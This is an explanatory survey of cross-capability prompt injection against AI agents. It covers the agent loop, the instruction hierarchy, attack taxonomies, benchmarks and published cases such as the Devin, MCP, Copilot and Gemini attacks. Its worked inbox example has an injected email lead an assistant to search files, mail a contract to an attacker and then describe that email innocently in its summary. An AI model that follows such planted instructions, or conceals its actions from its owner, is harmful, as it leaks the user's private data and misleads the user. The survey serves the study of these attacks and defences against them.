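# Prompt injection that escalates from one agent capability to another

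## How an injected instruction reaches a second capability

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that changes what the model does. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, dates the discovery to 2022, when his team at the company Preamble called it "command injection" and the programmer Simon Willison independently introduced the name "prompt injection".

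Early attacks mostly produced text, such as a leaked system prompt or an answer the developer had tried to block. Attacks on agents can do more harm because agents can act. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Each thing it can do through its tools, such as reading mail, searching files, sending messages or running code, is a capability. Cross-capability escalation happens when an agent reads an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or email, then carries it out with a different tool. This lets an attacker who controls what the agent reads also control what it does.

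### The agent loop

Take an assistant with access to one person's mailbox and documents. It can read mail, search files, send mail, write files and hand a subtask to another agent. Its owner asks for a summary of this morning's unread messages. Around the model sits a harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. An ordinary run goes like this:

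1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before its next step. At this point it holds the system instructions, a description of each tool and the owner's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it requests the unread mail.
3. The harness runs the function and appends the result, the full text of six emails, to the context.
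4. The harness invokes the model again on the longer context. The model writes the summary and marks its turn as finished, and the loop stops.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes the same cycle and a division of labour that matters for security. The harness labels every message with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and the model depends on these labels to identify where text came from. The model writes its own messages and usually picks the tool that will receive them, so the harness depends on it to choose the next action. At step 4 the model could have produced another tool call instead. Nothing in the basic loop ties that call to the owner's request, because each pass starts from the whole context, including whatever the last tool returned.

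### One stream of text

Developers see the context as a list of separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how software combines the messages into that sequence, using special tokens to mark each message's type. Their example is a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The system instructions come first, followed by the user's request to run a project's tests, the model's command, the failure report that the command returned, and the model's comment on the failure. The arrangement varies by provider. In Anthropic's interface, for example, tool results go inside user messages as specially marked blocks.

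The markers inform the model but don't constrain it. A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. This is the standard fix for SQL injection, and language models have no equivalent. McHugh reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the comparison misleads defenders who expect a similar fix. Current models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token, and some of the risk may be permanent. An email asking for a reply by Friday and an email asking the assistant to forward a contract both reach the model as requests in plain language, and a useful assistant has to understand both.

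The main defence inside the model is the instruction hierarchy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues compared the applications of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. They proposed that models defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. System instructions usually rank above user instructions, and tool results rank last. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority over the model's behaviour, based on how much the system or its designer trusts the source.

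OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places a ranking of instructions by authority, which the company calls the chain of command, at the core of the Model Spec. Under this ranking, instructions inside a tool result count only as information unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. In the inbox example, the agent should therefore follow the owner's request and treat any instructions in the six emails as information.

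The exception for delegated authority is necessary because a model that ignored every instruction in every tool result would resist injection well but would be a poor assistant. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's README file, which the agent receives as a tool result. But the exception means the model must still judge which instructions to follow. Under the *Model Spec*, the model should therefore consider how trustworthy the source is, how closely the instruction fits the task and what harm it could do.

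Following the hierarchy is also a learned behavior, so it can fail. He et al. argue that models acquire it partly through deliberate training and partly by accident, because replies in ordinary training conversations tend to follow system and user text. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give too much weight to lower-priority text, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification. Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would need the harness to label every piece of text correctly.

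### Indirect injection and the confused deputy

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for somebody else, rather than typing them as the user, as in direct injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for web search, fetching pages, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and touched no real system. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to read the address book and forward the message, so that the planted text could spread to the next assistant that processed it. This showed that an email the assistant read could make it send email, but the paper did not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

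They observed that an attacker may need to supply only a goal. In a test on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the injected text asked the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model worked out the conversation by itself. They also noted that an operation meant for reading can send data out. Fetching a web address transmits whatever the address contains, so an agent can leak a name by requesting a link with the name in it. The *Model Spec* accordingly lists web requests that carry sensitive data as side effects, alongside sending emails and deleting files. Security writers often separate tools that only read from privileged tools, which send, write, execute, pay or otherwise change something. The distinction is useful, but a web-fetching tool fits both categories.

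The attacker in these cases has no password or account on the victim's system, but the agent has both. Computer security calls this arrangement a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Administrators let the compiler write to its home directory so it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could specify a file for debugging output, and one user specified the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write to that directory.

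Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the program. The compiler could not specify which of the two to use for a given file. Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct when it was written. His remedy was a file reference that also carried permission to write to the file. He called this a "capability", a narrower sense of the word than the one common in writing about agents.

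The inbox assistant is a deputy of this kind. Its permissions come from its owner, but the text that steers it comes from both her and anyone who can email her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as an authorization bypass in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The paper also describes an inbox as both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. In one respect the agent is easier to misuse than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler's user could supply only a file name, in the place meant for one, whereas the sender of an email can influence which operation the agent performs. The NCSC calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase McHugh quotes.

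### What counts as escalation

The user's task and the system's policy together determine which tool calls are authorised. Cross-capability escalation occurs when untrusted content that arrived through one capability causes the agent to make a tool call outside that authorised set.

This set contains calls with their arguments, not whole tools. If the owner had asked the assistant to email the summary to her work address, a mail tool call with that address would be in the set, but one with a stranger's address would not. Ordinary permissions are less specific. Surapani and colleagues note that a standard access token with permission to send email does not encode the recipient, the content or the task.

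A call outside the set is an escalation only if an attacker's text caused it. The *Model Spec* mentions an assistant that responds to a request to clean up a desktop by deleting all the files. That call is outside the set, but it is a misunderstanding because no attacker's text produced it. In principle, one can check whether suspect text caused a call by removing the text and running the task again. Since a model's output can vary from run to run, the check may need several runs with the text and several without.

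The definition's weakness is that users rarely write the set down. Surapani and colleagues describe an "authorization envelope", an explicit record of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation that a task permits. They observe that someone who asks an agent to triage some tickets has stated a goal but not these limits. OpenAI's specification describes a similar "scope of autonomy", which would list the allowed tools, a maximum cost and a deadline. Without such a record, anyone judging whether a call was authorised has to work out what the user meant.

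That becomes hard when the user has told the agent to obey a document. In one example from the specification, an employee asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an intruder has added an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. The employee did authorise the agent to follow the page, but OpenAI prefers that it question the instruction and ask for confirmation. The inbox case is much clearer, since no sensible reading of "summarise my unread mail" covers sending a contract to a stranger.

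A jailbreak differs from escalation in who overrides whom. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's safety rules, and prompt injection as a tool response overriding the user. Escalation need not involve any forbidden act, since the assistant would forward a file if its owner asked. For this reason, McHugh distinguishes abusing existing capabilities from bypassing a model's safety training.

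An injection can also succeed without reaching a second tool. Greshake and colleagues prompted Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results. Such a summary could do serious harm by leading a reader to a bad medical or financial decision, even though the agent has taken no unauthorised action.

In classic privilege escalation, an intruder gains permissions that the system never granted, for example by turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. When an injected instruction reaches a second capability, the agent usually already has permission to use it. If the owner has allowed the agent to send mail, a check on whether it may use the mail tool will pass during the attack, as it does in normal use.

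The literature has several names for this. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses "agent hijacking", and McHugh records "LLM Scope Violation" as the security firm Aim Security's term for a related failure. He and colleagues use the narrower term "instruction privilege escalation" for a harness moving an attacker's text to a higher level of instruction. Because these terms overlap, readers should not rely on them to tell whether two papers studied the same attack.

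### The hijacked run

Now suppose an attacker sent one of the six unread emails. It looks like a routine question about an invoice. Further down, the attacker addresses any software handling the mailbox and claims that its summary will be incomplete until it finds the current supplier contract and sends a copy to an outside address. The owner makes the same request, and the first three steps do not change, because summarizing the unread emails requires reading the attacker's.

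At step 4 the model calls the file-search tool instead of writing a summary. The harness confirms that the assistant is allowed to search files, runs the search, and appends the contract to the context. On the next pass the model calls the mail tool to send the contract to the attacker's address. The assistant is also allowed to send mail, so the harness runs that call too. On the last pass the model writes a good summary that describes the attacker's message as a question about an invoice. The owner gets the summary she asked for and has no obvious reason to look further.

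Both extra calls were outside the authorised set. The file search alone disclosed nothing to the attacker, but it put private data into the context, which the mail tool could then send out. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. The attacker needed only the owner's email address and a fair guess about the assistant's tools. A different message could have targeted the file-writing tool, to affect later sessions, or the agent the assistant can delegate to.

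The *Model Spec* gives a similar example. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it for colleagues. A postscript to the article asks the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and send any matches to an outside address. The assistant complies with the spec if it drafts the email, points out the strange request and sends nothing unless the user asks again. It violates the spec if it starts searching. This example is harder than the inbox case in one way, because the pasted text arrives in the user's own message. The role label therefore doesn't distinguish the postscript from the user's request, and the model has to infer that the postscript is not the user's.

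Testers of the inbox assistant would have to define a successful attack, since the assistant might search the files but stop before sending any mail. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker's goal is reached. It should be reported with its denominator. For example, He and colleagues report a mean of 97.3% for one attack, counting only attempts in which the injected text had already gained a higher instruction level, and 80.3% for another, counting every attempt.

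## How the attacks are classified

Researchers classify these attacks for different purposes, so the same attack can fall into a different class in each scheme. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by the properties that determine which defences can work. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the mechanism that caused the compromise. McHugh divides an injection into its working parts, much as an analyst would with malware. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) traces how an attack develops over a long interaction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates attack texts that follow a hand-made strategy from those found by algorithmic search.

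### Nine properties that matter to a defence

Chang and colleagues classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it. They need all three because the user may have told the agent to follow the document that contains the instruction, as in the company wiki example.

They included a property only if no other property covered it and if changing it would affect a defence, for example by changing what the defence must observe or where it must intervene. Nine properties qualified, each with two categories. The right-hand column shows how their definitions apply to the attack on the inbox assistant.

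| Property | The two categories | The inbox attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted, under the system's own policy | Untrusted, if the policy distrusts outside senders |
| Fragmentation | One injected text, or several that work together | One text |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden in the view a user would inspect | Visible |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable directly, or only after decoding or translation | Readable directly |
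| Conditionality | Unconditional, or dependent on a stated condition | Unconditional |
| Agent state modification | Leaves the agent's stored state alone, or changes it | Leaves it alone |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic for the user's task | Off-topic |
| Intended effect | Tool-selection manipulation or content-only manipulation | Tool-selection manipulation |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | Preserves it |

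Classifying attacks by intended effect comes closest to identifying cross-capability escalation, but the match is not exact. Tool-selection manipulation adds, removes, replaces or reorders the agent's actions. Content-only manipulation changes an argument or the wording of a response, but not the sequence of actions. If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, an injected instruction to pay it is tool-selection manipulation, and an instruction to report $50 instead of $500 is content-only. An attack that does both counts as tool-selection manipulation.

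If an attacker changes only the recipient of an email that the owner requested, the attack counts as content-only manipulation, because the assistant was going to call the mail tool anyway. The call is still an escalation, and a defence that checks only tool names and their order would miss it. An injection that only removes an action counts as tool-selection manipulation, even though the agent makes no unauthorised call.

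Agent state modification covers lasting changes to memories, preferences, configuration and skills (reusable files of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task). Chang and colleagues contrast an instruction to send the attacker one invoice with an instruction to store a rule that sends every invoice. Deleting the document that contained the instruction does not remove the stored rule. The agent may also load the rule as trusted guidance in a later session, so a defence that restricts untrusted sources no longer applies to it.

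Fragmentation is the number of separate texts the attacker uses, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. The inbox attack needs one text, although the agent makes two extra calls. An attack on the coding agent Devin needed two web pages. The first led Devin to serve its files from a local web server and visit the second page, which led it to open that server to the internet. A filter that inspects each page separately may not flag either one.

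Conditional attacks are a problem for a different group of defences, those that run the agent on a masked or dummy task and watch for odd behaviour. For example, an instruction that applies only when the user asks to pay an invoice stays inactive during such a test. The inbox attacker's claim that the summary would be incomplete is only a pretext, since the message asks for the contract unconditionally.

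The labels for state modification, intended effect and task completion describe what the attacker wanted, not what the agent did. The inbox attack therefore keeps its "preserves" label even if the assistant never finishes the summary. This keeps the labels stable from run to run, but testers must record the outcome separately.

### Real cases and gaps in the benchmarks

Chang and colleagues applied the scheme to six publicly documented attacks, which they chose for variety rather than as a representative sample. One was the attack on Devin that used two web pages. Another used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover, describe and call external tools. In that attack, a planted issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish what it found. Two others targeted Claude. In one, invisible text in a skill led it to run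 a command. In the other, it decoded and executed an encoded command in a PDF of setup instructions.

The other two cases are content-only. A document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to store a malicious instruction after the user answered a harmless follow-up question. This attack is labeled content-only even though it made Copilot write to its memory, because the annotation rules exclude any action whose sole purpose is to change stored state. Someone who searched for escalations by the tool-selection label alone would miss it.

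The last case involved a spreadsheet and a command-line assistant on a Mac. The injected instruction made the model place customer data inside a formatting code in its reply. The Terminal program interpreted the code and sent the data out in a network request. The injection did not make the agent call any tool, so the case falls outside a definition of escalation based on unauthorised tool calls.

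The scheme also exposed gaps in nine published benchmarks. Most of their attacks are visible, readable, unconditional and contained in one text, and do not modify stored state. The scheme's nine properties have two categories each, which gives 36 pairs of properties and 144 combinations of categories. Chang and colleagues found 19 of these combinations (13.2%) in none of the benchmarks. The gaps are concentrated among the less common categories, such as hidden, conditional and state-modifying attacks. Of the 36 combinations that join two such categories, 15 are missing. Having more samples does not close these gaps. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, has 208,095 distinct attack samples, but they are organised around four scenarios.

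A small experiment suggests that the gaps can matter. The researchers took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and rewrote each one to be conditional, on-topic and content-only. Against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, but seven of the rewritten ones did (17.5%). With CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, one succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

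The researchers chose Luna partly because it resisted all 40 original attacks, so the rewritten attacks could not have done worse. The exact rates are also uncertain because there were only 40 cases. Still, the result shows that a score of zero on familiar attacks does not guarantee a score of zero on attacks with other properties.

### One cause for each attack

For the systematic review *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 candidate sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, kept 98, and extracted 284 "atomic" attacks from them. The same malicious instruction in a web page, an email and a document can count as one attack because the mechanism is the same. But two attacks in one file count separately if one relies on the model following text and the other on the computer running code.

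Each attack goes into exactly one of eight classes. One class involves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents from a store and adds them to the context.

| Class | Attacks | What decides membership |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | Manipulation of a tool's interface, such as its description |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | Confusion between instructions and data |
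| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | A compromised reusable component, such as a skill or software package |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | 34 | Poisoned memory or retrieval data that the attack cannot do without |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | Exploitation of the way an agent operates a computer or runs code |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 | An implanted backdoor that a trigger activates |
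| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | Interaction or spread between agents |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | Manipulation of goals, task state or planning |

The reviewers classify each attack by its decisive causal mechanism and record the target, delivery channel, capability abused and resulting harm in separate fields. They illustrate the rule with a backdoor that took effect while an agent was using tools. One coder chose the tool class because the malicious behaviour appeared during tool use. The other chose the backdoor class, which was also the final decision, because the compromise had happened earlier and only became active during tool use.

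By this rule, the inbox attack counts as both prompt injection and action hijacking. It does not belong to the tool class because it uses the mail tool without tampering with the tool's interface. The eight classes therefore do not show which capability an attacker reached.

The reviewers also record where an attacker inserts malicious content and what later activates it. In 28 attacks, external content takes effect as soon as the agent processes it, as in the inbox attack. In 33, the attacker alters a tool's description or schema and waits for the agent to select or call the tool. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 activate when the agent recalls the poisoned material. This may happen in a later session, so a scan of a single turn can miss these attacks. Some of the patterns follow from the definitions. For example, all 19 backdoor attacks activate on a trigger because the class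 is defined that way.

The two coders chose the same class for 78.6% of the 159 attacks that both had identified and classified. They agreed less about what counted as an attack. One coder listed 280 and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both lists. The reviewers later resolved the differences by checking the sources. The class sizes also reflect what researchers have written about, so the counts of 70 tool attacks and 57 prompt injections are weak evidence of which is more common in practice.

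Truong-Le and colleagues also catalogued 452 safeguards. Of these, 247 aim to prevent an attack, 141 to detect it and 48 to contain the damage. Only 14 repair a compromised state and two support recovery. The sources link a safeguard to a particular attack in 660 cases, but in 382 of those nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack. Among the 278 tested links, the reviewers rated protection strong in 32 (about 5% of all 660), partial in 107 and limited in 139. Agreement between the coders was weak on some safeguard fields, such as which component a safeguard protects (41%).

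### The parts of an injection and the stages of a campaign

McHugh works at a smaller scale, inside a single injection. His model has seven components, and any one attack may lack some of them:

- The carrier is the ordinary-looking material around the instruction. In the inbox attack it is the question about an invoice.
- The delivery vector is the route into the model's input, here indirect delivery by email.
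- Concealment hides or disguises the instruction from people, filters or the model. The inbox attacker uses none.
- The context-break tries to end the trusted instructions so that the model treats what follows as a new command. The inbox attacker does without this too.
- Privilege escalation changes what the agent is willing or able to do.
- The payload states the attacker's objectives, in order. Here they are to find the contract and then send it.
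- The return channel carries the result to the attacker, in this case by email.

McHugh splits privilege escalation into two types because the literature uses the phrase for both. Alignment bypass defeats a model's safety training, while capability abuse misuses permissions the agent already has. An analyst can record an attack as either type, both or neither. McHugh classes EchoLeak, an attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, as mainly capability abuse, and the inbox attack fits the same type. Refusal training may do little against such attacks because they don't have to request anything forbidden.

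He also advises analysts to label an attack by its intended tool and effect rather than its wording, because a model can turn many different phrasings into the same action. A security team can then recognise two attacks with no words in common as the same technique. Classifying an attack with several objectives takes judgement, since analysts can disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins.

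The Promptware Kill Chain, by Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi (2026), covers whole campaigns. McHugh lists its seven stages as initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. Command and control means that the attacker keeps sending instructions to the compromised system. Attacks can skip stages or take them in another order. The paper surveys 36 studies and incidents. According to McHugh, the surveyed attacks from 2023 covered two or three stages, while a substantial share of those up to early 2026 covered four or more.

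The inbox attack clearly includes initial access and an action on the objective. Whether it includes lateral movement depends on the definition. In network security, the term usually means spreading to another machine or account, and the inbox attack stays within the owner's account. But McHugh applies the term to actions "across tools or users", which would include the step from file search to mail.

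Two industry catalogues use broader labels. OWASP, a software security foundation, lists prompt injection as LLM01 in its 2025 Top 10 for language-model applications. McHugh notes that OWASP describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so capability abuse and alignment bypass can share one entry. An LLM01 label on the inbox attack would not show that the attacker had reached the mail tool. The other, MITRE ATLAS, catalogues tactics and techniques used against AI systems. McHugh recommends its vocabulary for sharing attack reports, and suggests adding MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue when an injection reaches a conventional target such as a database or a command shell.

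### Attacks that develop over many turns

Asif and colleagues built BLINDSPOT to test whether agents keep to the right limits over long interactions, which average 14.7 turns. It has 22 attack families, among them tool chaining, memory poisoning and the reuse of an expired approval. Six axes describe each family:

- the source of the hostile influence
- the component it targets
- the mechanism
- the pattern over time
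- the resulting harm
- the attacker's knowledge

A family can have several values on one axis. The user is a source in 13 families, the environment in six, tools in five and memory in four. BLINDSPOT therefore covers more than indirect injection. In many of its attacks, a user starts with reasonable requests and gradually adds urgency or false claims of approval.

The definition of escalation needs the time axis because an agent's permissions can change during a conversation. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to share a confidential report outside the company only while a manager's approval is active. If the approval expires partway through, the same call with the same arguments leaves the authorised set. Anyone judging the call has to know what the agent was allowed to do at that moment, not just what the user requested at the start.

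All 13 models tested failed more often in longer interactions. GPT-4o completed a prohibited action in 5% of adversarial runs with one turn and in 22% over the full interaction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model on this measure, the figures were 0% and 2%. These are not success rates for indirect injection, because so many families involve a hostile user.

The inbox attack would be unusual in BLINDSPOT because it takes only one exchange, and only three of the 22 families are one-shot. Its source could be classed as the environment, since an outsider wrote the email, or as tool output, since the mail tool returned it. The harm is unauthorised disclosure. The run would count as an unsafe completion because the agent performed a prohibited action, even though its summary was good.

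### Where the schemes disagree

The disagreements are easier to see if the attacker keeps the same goal but puts the text somewhere else. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses ten risk categories and assigns tool-related harms by root cause. Under this scheme, the inbox attack is indirect prompt injection, as it is in *Agents of Chaos*.

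If the attacker puts the same instruction in the description of an MCP tool, Truong-Le and colleagues would move the attack to their tool class. Li and colleagues would leave it under indirect injection, which they define to include malicious tool specifications. If a compromised agent passes the instruction to another agent, Truong-Le and colleagues would put the attack in their multi-agent class, while Li and colleagues list "cross-agent injection" under indirect injection too. The two reviews' totals for "prompt injection" therefore cannot be compared directly. Narrower lists, such as the 12 attack types in MCP Security Bench, divide their field more finely than either review does.

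Classifying attacks by harm also causes disagreement. Wang and colleagues assign 30 of 37 attack papers to compromises of integrity, such as hijacked actions, and only four to confidentiality. The inbox attack could go in either group because it hijacks the agent's actions to leak a contract. They observe that confidentiality attacks increasingly converge with hijacking, so the low count should not be taken as evidence that leaks are rare. Their main division separates "heuristic" attacks, which are written by hand (23 papers), from those in which an algorithm searches for the most effective wording (14 papers). This doesn't help classify the inbox attack by harm, since the mail tool would send the same contract to the same address in both cases.

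Even a single scheme leaves room for judgement. Chang and colleagues count booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, yet they label the GitHub attack on-topic because its actions came through the workflow the user had authorised. The inbox attack is off-topic if the task is read as summarising new messages, but arguably on-topic if it is read as handling correspondence.

### Four crossings

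Attacks that escalate from one capability to another can also be ordered by the boundary that the attacker's influence crosses. None of these researchers use this ordering, so the matches below are inferences from their definitions.

| Crossing | Chang and colleagues | Truong-Le and colleagues | Asif and colleagues | Kill-chain stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading to acting | Tool-selection manipulation, or content-only manipulation of a tool's arguments | Prompt injection and action hijacking; computer-use and coding-agent attacks | Environment injection | Initial access; actions on objective |
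| One tool to another | Usually tool-selection manipulation; no property counts the tools | Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks; goal, task and planning manipulation | Tool chaining | Reconnaissance; lateral movement, if it includes movement between tools |
| Writing to later control | Agent state modification, often with a condition | Memory and RAG poisoning; agent skills and supply-chain attacks; some backdoors | Memory poisoning | Persistence; command and control |
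| One agent to another | No separate property; the authors suggest propagation as a possible addition | Multi-agent attacks | No separate source category for other agents | Lateral movement |

One attack can belong in several rows. The inbox attack crosses from reading to acting when the assistant searches the files, then from one tool to another when it emails the contract, so adding up the rows would count it twice.

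Other attacks do not clearly fit any row. A false summary can mislead the owner without any unauthorised call, and in the spreadsheet case the Terminal program sent the data out. Thirteen attacks in *Agents of Chaos* begin with a change to the model's weights, an adapter or a template, before the agent has read anything for the user. No row covers hostile users who persuade an agent to misuse its tools either, although such users account for much of BLINDSPOT.

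Attacks in the same row can need different defences. A filter that examines each input separately might catch the inbox attacker's plain request but miss instructions split between two web pages, even though both attacks escalate from reading to acting. The rows also don't show how much damage is possible. An attack on an assistant that can mail only its owner's colleagues shares a row with an attack on a coding agent that can run any command with its owner's credentials, because both escalate from reading to acting.

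## From reading to acting: one injected instruction, one unwanted tool call

The simplest escalation takes one planted text and one unwanted tool call. Suppose the attacker's email asks the inbox assistant only to forward the morning's messages to an outside address, with no file search in between. Six things must happen for this to work, and each can fail:

1. The assistant calls the tool that returns the attacker's email. The attack fails if the owner never asks about her mail, or if the assistant answers without looking.
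2. The harness adds the email to the context. A filter may remove the instruction first, or the harness may cut off a long message before the instruction appears.
3. The model treats the instruction as a request. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy treats it as information about the email.
4. The model selects a privileged tool that can do what the attacker wants. If the assistant has no such tool, the attack ends here.
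5. The model fills in the arguments. If it gets the address wrong, the call is still unauthorised, but the attacker receives nothing.
6. The harness runs the call. A permission rule can block it, and so can an owner who refuses a confirmation prompt.

A test that records only whether the message was sent cannot show which step stopped a failed attack. A model that never reads the injected instruction gets the same score as one that reads it and refuses, although only the refusal is evidence of resistance.

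### Where attacks stop

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tried to separate these two outcomes. ReAct agents alternate written reasoning with tool calls. The study used 20 scenarios, four in each of five categories: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, escalating privileges and deleting data. Each scenario paired a user's goal with a sequence of three tools that would achieve it.

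Rashidi planted an instruction in the result of one tool at a time and called its position the injection depth. An attack succeeded only if the attacker's target, such as an email address or a file path, appeared in the arguments of a tool that acts. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, gave these results over 20 runs at each depth:

| Position of the instruction | Runs that got that far | Runs that followed it | Success rate over all 20 runs |
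|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the drop after the first tool came from agents that finished early. In one scenario, the user asked what meetings were scheduled that week. When the calendar result contained the instruction, the agent emailed the attacker. When Rashidi moved the instruction to a contact lookup, the agent answered from the calendar and never looked up a contact. File tasks were an exception because the agent had to find and open a file before summarising it. In these tasks, an instruction in the second result succeeded in three of four runs.

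Among the runs that got far enough to encounter the instruction, the share that followed it also fell, from 67% to 57% to 29%. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may commit the agent to its task, but acknowledges other explanations, such as differences between long and short tasks. Seven runs per position are too few to decide between them. Rashidi also inferred whether an agent had encountered the instruction from the number of tool calls it made, which is imperfect because agents can call tools out of order. The zeros in the last two rows mostly reflect the test's design, since no task needed more than three tools.

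Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injected instructions at any depth. With the instruction in the first result, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs and used tools without obeying in the other 11. Rashidi warns that the attack's success rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment forced Haiku to use tools. The 11 runs with tool use suggest otherwise, but they are too few to rule out a true rate of about a quarter.

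The wording of the instruction probably affected GPT-4o-mini too. With the instruction in the first tool's result, 15 of 20 attacks succeeded when the text assigned the agent a new role, 12 when it claimed urgent authority, 11 when it presented the extra action as helpful to the user, and 5 when it stated the action plainly. Rashidi compared each version only with the authority one and found no significant difference (p = 0.054 for the plain version). The same test gives p of about 0.004 for the role version against the plain one, but that comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it should be treated with some caution.

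The authority wording failed at every depth in five scenarios. In one, the user wanted a thank-you email for the team and the attacker wanted a hidden copy. By contrast, the agent did forward a financial report the user had asked it to find and summarise. Rashidi suggests that injection works better when the attacker's action resembles the user's task, but did not design the scenarios to test this.

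Limiting the number of turns made almost no difference. The success rate for the first tool was 60% with a limit of three or five turns and 65% with a limit of seven. The rates for the second and third tools did not change. A summary diagram in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, which conflicts with the paper's results table and text. An attack may need only two calls, one to read the text and one to act on it, so it could finish within even the shortest limit.

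### Which text caused the call

Even when an agent has read an attacker's text, its next call may have another cause. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part of the context contributed. They divide the context at step t into three parts:

```
C_t = (U, H_t, S_t)
```

U is the user's request. H_t is the trusted context, such as system instructions and tool descriptions. S_t is the set of untrusted spans, such as tool results. When the agent proposes a call Y to a privileged tool, they remove one part X of the context and measure how much less likely the call becomes:

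```
Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C_t) − log P(Y | C_t without X)
```

This resembles removing the suspect text and running the task again, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of many repeated runs. In an invented example, the inbox assistant has a 60% chance of forwarding the messages to the attacker. Without the owner's request for a summary, the chance falls only to 50%, so Δ_U is about 0.2. Without the tool result that contains the attacker's email, it falls to 0.1%, so Δ_S is about 6.4. The attacker's text therefore had far more influence on the call than the owner's request. Kim and colleagues also divide each score by the length of the model's output, so that longer outputs do not get larger scores.

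In AgentDojo runs without an attack, the user's request had the most influence on privileged calls. In successful attacks, its influence fell, often to near zero, while the influence of one untrusted span of text rose sharply. The researchers call this reversal a "dominance shift". When they removed the malicious instructions from that span, its influence fell and the user's request again had the most influence.

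The method has limits. Kim and colleagues treat each tool result as one span, so if one call returned all six emails, the score would apply to the whole batch. If two separate results carried the same instruction, removing either would leave the other in place, so both might get low scores. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss effects that appear only when several spans change together, but they argue that attackers would find it hard to spread an instruction so thinly that no span stands out.

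A high score also does not prove that a call was unauthorised. If the user wants a coding agent to follow a README, that README should strongly influence the agent's calls. The scores help with the causal half of the definition of escalation, but someone still has to decide whether the user authorised the call.

### From a calendar invitation to home devices

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that injected text could make a commercial assistant take actions. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts and demonstrated 14 attack scenarios using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. In the best-known ones, text in an invitation's title led Gemini to operate devices in a researcher's home.

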